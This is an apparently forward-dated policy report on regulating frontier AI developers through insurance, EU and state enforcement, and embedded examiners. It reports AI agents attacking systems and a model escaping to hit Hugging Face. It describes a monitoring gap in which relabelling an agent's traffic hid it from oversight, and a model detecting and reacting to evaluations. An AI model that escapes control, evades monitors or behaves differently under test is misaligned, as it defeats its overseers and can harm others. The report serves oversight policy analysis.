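The second layer gives each owner a financial reason to care about safety at the others. The first layer paid out after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, when insurers gave money to families who had evacuated. They eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. Nobody knows how the system would handle a much larger accident. In 2016 Japan's government estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at 21.5 trillion yen, then about $190 billion, or more than ten times the American pool. Critics call the limit a subsidy because the public would bear any costs above it.

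Weil and others also want to require frontier developers to carry insurance. Cristian Trout, who has written about the nuclear precedent, proposed in 2024 that the government act as insurer of last resort for AI catastrophes and charge developers according to their risk. Insurers might also inspect developers regularly, since an insurer that would have to pay if model weights were stolen has a reason to check how well they are protected.

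The main objection is that insurers don't know what to charge. To cover a $10 billion loss, an insurer would need a yearly premium of at least $10 million if it put the yearly chance of that loss at 1 in 1,000, but at least $200 million if it put the chance at 1 in 50. Some American insurers have already sought to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. A pool would also have far fewer members than the nuclear one, and a weakness they all shared could cause several large claims at once.

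Supporters of compulsory insurance can reply that insurers covered the first reactors with almost no accident records, by inspecting them and limiting the payout. Even an inaccurate premium gives the developer a reason to fix weaknesses if it rises whenever an inspector finds one. But a limited payout leaves the worst catastrophes uninsured, so compulsory insurance would mainly prevent catastrophes that begin with the same failures as smaller accidents.

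### Enforcement so far

The European Commission gained its powers over general-purpose AI developers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set of requests about security, outside testing and the monitoring of models on the market, and another to more than 30 companies about copyright and training data.

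In October, news reports said the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these cases, arguing that it applies only to models already on the market and that some of the attacks came from models still in testing. According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official told reporters that the Act doesn't apply during testing but does once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. That reading may be challenged in court. Even if the Commission wins, the Act would apply only after a model escapes, when the main safeguard has already failed.

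On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said formal investigations were a possible next step.

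California's lawsuit against OpenAI is at an early stage, and New York and Illinois have nothing to enforce before 2027, so it is too early to say how strictly any of these states will apply their laws.

### Are the harms too speculative to regulate?

Opponents argue that these laws impose definite burdens to prevent harms that may never happen. Each state has its own forms and deadlines, and time spent on paperwork leaves safety teams less time for safety work. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) mentions a federal order directing officials to challenge state AI laws that interfere with a light national standard.

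Like other cheap safeguards, though, the state laws could be worth their cost even if a catastrophe is very unlikely. Suppose compliance costs a developer $10 million a year. The main duties apply only to companies with revenue over $500 million, so this would be less than 2% of revenue for the smallest of them and 0.05% for one with $20 billion. If ten developers each paid $10 million, the laws would be worth their cost if they reduced the yearly chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe by one in a million. If we counted only the billion-dollar harm in the legal definition, they would have to reduce its yearly chance by ten percentage points.

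The developers don't seem to find the burden excessive. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, which passed the House unanimously and the Senate with only five votes against, according to the Daily Herald. The revenue threshold makes it less likely that they supported the bill to hold back smaller rivals. Their support may also mean that the laws require little more than these companies were already doing.

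Even someone who dismisses the worst outcomes could want companies to report break-ins like those of 2026 promptly and let an outsider check whether they keep their promises.

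## Examiners inside AI companies

An embedded examiner is an outside assessor with ongoing access to an AI developer's internal systems, staff and records. That access would address a weakness of annual audits, in which the auditor sees what the company has prepared for the visit. American regulators have long used similar arrangements in nuclear power stations and large banks, with mixed results.

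### Inspectors in reactors and banks

The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant. The owner must give them the same access its own employees have, and staff may not warn one another that an inspector is coming. Inspectors can look at almost anything. They can't close the plant themselves, but they report to the NRC, which has that power.

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid had leaked from a cracked nozzle and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still contained the reactor's high-pressure water.

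Inspectors were on site for years while the hole grew. In 2000, NRC staff came across evidence of rust-coloured deposits on the lid but didn't recognise what they meant. In late 2001, the NRC drafted an order to shut the plant for an inspection by the end of the year. The owner, FirstEnergy, objected, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later found that the NRC had made this decision partly to save the company money. FirstEnergy had also misled the NRC about the lid's condition, and in 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution.

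Bank examiners can inspect all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Their agencies can order changes, fine the bank or remove its managers. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keeps examiners permanently inside banks with more than $500 billion in assets.

Silicon Valley Bank was smaller, and a dedicated Federal Reserve team supervised it. The bank had roughly tripled in size in two years and bought long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 its customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed it the next day. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The supervisors had underestimated some weaknesses and were slow to make the bank fix those they found.

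Part of each failure came after someone had noticed a problem. If an examiner has a 90% chance of noticing a serious fault and an 80% chance of reporting it clearly, and the agency then has a 50% chance of acting in time, the examiner prevents the harm only 36% of the time. Raising the chance of noticing the fault to 99% increases this to about 40%, while raising the agency's chance of acting in time to 90% increases it to about 65%.

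### What a test before release misses

Most outside assessors of frontier AI test a model through an external interface before its release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 GovAI paper by Charnock, Williams and colleagues, argues that these tests reveal little about how a developer uses and controls its models internally.

During three weeks inside Anthropic, METR found gaps in the company's monitoring of AI agents. One monitoring system covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic and removed it from monitoring altogether. METR thought this would be very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure. Another bug left some agents started by other agents unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours of METR finding it.

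Examiners could also watch a model during training, when bad behaviour may appear and then become hidden. Charnock and colleagues cite a study of OpenAI's o3 model in which signs that it had detected it was being evaluated rose from 2% to over 20% during one phase of training. A model might later stop showing these signs but still behave differently when it detects a test, and someone who tested only the finished version would have no reason to suspect this. Examiners could also look at models that the company does not plan to release.

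Examiners inside a company could also talk to its staff, such as engineers who may know about undocumented gaps in its safeguards. An examiner who attends meetings can compare the written procedure with what people do.

### Who appoints, who pays and who can stop work

Charnock and colleagues recommend that examiners work continuously, with the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments. The examiners would publish detailed reports at least every three months. The developer could remove sensitive information but not findings it disliked, and the examiners would say whether the removals affected their conclusions. A named senior employee would have to respond, and serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board. In time, the most serious concerns would go to a government body if the board failed to act.

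None of their options lets the examiner stop work. They largely leave the parties to agree on an examiner, but they want examiners to avoid significant commercial ties to the developer and payments that depend on the findings.

Who chooses the examiner probably matters more than who pays. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency get most of their money from the companies they oversee, but a power company can't replace its inspector with a friendlier one, as an AI developer could if it hired its own examiner.

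The paper also discusses possible problems for developers. Examiners might carry trade secrets to a competitor. Courts might demand the examiners' notes, just as one ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Developers' staff would have to spend time helping examiners, and few organisations are qualified to carry out the examinations. The proposed remedies include requiring examiners to use company laptops, limiting the copies they can take off site, and making them wait before joining a rival. With strict enough rules, examiners might be less of a risk to trade secrets than employees, who can often move straight to a competitor.

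Employees might censor themselves or move sensitive conversations to channels the examiners can't see. Unannounced checks would help less with this than with records staged for the examiners.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done

On 12 September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei promised them "ongoing, employee-like access" so they could check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and assess how it trains its models. Altman said OpenAI would adopt the approach too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

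Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded examiner. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had published an open letter opposing such commercial ties. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November.

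OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Under Apollo's agreement, which is among the most detailed, six people will spend four months assessing whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice. They can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, but they can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers analyse what happens inside the models.

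These projects are useful, but thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that they fall well short of Altman's promise. They are temporary, the assessors can't read the company's internal messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the projects is meant to check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, which was the main purpose of Amodei's original proposal.

Both companies have also argued with evaluators about publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people who said the companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, weeks after both had endorsed independent reporting. Anthropic said this didn't describe all its discussions. It lets past evaluators decide what to publish but keeps the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it only removes confidential information and doesn't ask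 to approve the full text.

In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, employees will tell examiners less if they think they could be fired for talking to them.

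### From a promise to a licence

On 29 September, President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord lists four safety measures, including working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" (quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). It is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", and it doesn't specify how the reviews should work.

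Several federal proposals would make outside scrutiny compulsory. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes a draft under which evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Evaluators would have 72 hours to tell the department about an imminent risk of catastrophe, which the draft defines much as California's law does. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, which no other official could do.

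This threshold is high. If an examiner found that nobody was monitoring a third of a company's agents, that would be a serious fault, but probably not an imminent billion-dollar loss. The draft would also override some state laws, possibly including those that require outside audits. A rival House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, summarised in MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, combines federal standards with continuous testing and an independent audit before release.

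Unlike the draft bill, Amodei's November essay lists embedded evaluators as a separate requirement for legislation, alongside testing and audits.

A licence would be stricter still. The developer would need permission to train and run its most capable models, and the examiner could suspend that permission. A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposes a weaker requirement, under which developers would have to submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for evaluation before releasing them (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). But a rule about release wouldn't have stopped the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

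| | White House accord | Anthropic's draft bill | A licence examiners can suspend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the company refuse outside scrutiny? | Yes | No | Only by giving up the work |
| What follows an alarming finding? | Nothing specified | A report to the Commerce Department within 72 hours | An immediate, temporary stop |
| Who can stop the work? | The company | A federal judge | The examiner, then a regulator or court |

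Even the NRC doesn't let a resident inspector shut down a reactor. An examiner at an AI company might need more power because agents can do a great deal of damage in the days it takes a regulator to meet. To limit mistakes, the law could let an examiner suspend one activity for three days, after which the regulator would have to confirm or lift the suspension. If a suspension costs the developer $50 million, it is worthwhile if it has more than a 1 in 200 chance of preventing a $10 billion loss. Examiners would often be wrong, so the law would have to protect them when they made mistakes.

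### What the new Congress could pass

Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November, by Wiblin's count. If every Democratic senator supported an AI bill, it would need four Republican votes to reach the 60 that overcome a filibuster. Wiblin thinks this is probably achievable, since Republican voters are about as worried about AI as Democratic voters, and Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senator Ted Cruz have drafted a bill on catastrophic risks with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

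Trump opposes binding rules, though, and can veto them. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so at least 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives would have to vote against him. Wiblin, who wants much stronger regulation, doubts that a bill could get this support without losing most of its force.

He suggests ways to get around a veto. Congress could attach AI measures to bills that a president would find hard to refuse, such as the annual defence bill. The Senate could hold up nominees for jobs that involve AI. Committees could also question company staff under oath, much as a bank examiner can, and the president can't veto a hearing. Compulsory incident reports seem more likely to pass than resident examiners, and a licensing requirement seems very unlikely before 2029 unless there is a disaster or Trump changes his mind.

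### If the company or the examiner's employer became the threat

Under the accord, a developer's new chief executive who wanted to hide a dangerous model could end the examiners' contract. If the examiners were there only for a four-month pilot, she could wait for them to leave. A legal right of access would be more robust, because she couldn't withdraw it.

Examiners might still come to favor the company they oversee, which is usually called capture. People who share an office for years become friends, and some examiners will hope for a job at the company. Senior bank examiners can't take paid work from a bank they examined for a year after they leave their agency, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rotates its inspectors. AI examiners should face both rules, and a regulator should choose them and pay them from a levy on developers. The case of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant shows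 that these safeguards aren't enough, since NRC inspectors already rotated and FirstEnergy, the plant's owner, couldn't choose them. The pressure there was on the agency itself, so an AI regulator should also have to publish its reasons when it overrules its staff.

An examiner's employer can also have reasons to suppress a finding. Accenture has other business with Anthropic that an unwelcome report could endanger. Public employers can face similar concerns. In 2012 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York dismissed Carmen Segarra, its examiner at Goldman Sachs, who said her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit. Charnock and colleagues want examiners to be able to report serious dangers to the authorities without retaliation from the developer or their own organisation. Using examiners from two unconnected employers would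 also help, because a finding made by both would stay hidden only if both employers suppressed it.

Secrecy makes all this easier to hide. Bank examiners' findings are confidential, so Silicon Valley Bank's depositors didn't know about the 31 open problems. Banks have a reason for this confidentiality, because publishing the problems might have started the run earlier. An AI company has no depositors to start a run, so its main reasons for confidentiality are trade secrets and security. Examiners could publish a version of their findings without those details and send the full version to a regulator. Someone other than the company should settle disputes about what to remove.

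An honest examiner also can't report a fault she doesn't recognise. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from test results about a model outside the settings of the test. METR and Redwood had so much material to examine at OpenAI that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Larger teams drawn from several organisations would help, and would also make it possible to estimate how many faults everyone has missed. Suppose one team finds 20 faults and another, working separately, finds 15, including 10 that the first team also found. The second team has found half of the first team's faults, so it has probably found about half of all the faults. That suggests a total of about 30, of which the two teams have found 25. If both teams tend to overlook the same kind of fault, the true number is higher.

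### If the government became the threat

Government examiners would learn about a company's most capable models before almost anyone else. A president who wanted to punish a company could use the examiners to look for a pretext. A court found that the administration had unlawfully punished Anthropic. Examiners could also help a president who wanted to seize power find out which model to demand. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would increase this danger by requiring developers to hand over model weights on request.

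Examiners rarely need their own copy of what they inspect. European Central Bank inspectors work in locked rooms at the bank they are inspecting, with read-only access to its systems, and AI examiners could do the same. The law could forbid AI examiners to pass what they learn to the military or intelligence agencies, except to report a danger. A court could keep the record of what they opened.

A hostile government might remove the examiners. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is formally independent, but Trump dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025. Some examiners should therefore work for private nonprofits, with a legal right to stay at the developer and report directly to Congress. They couldn't stop a president who controlled the company and ignored the courts, but he would have to expel them first, and people outside the company would notice.
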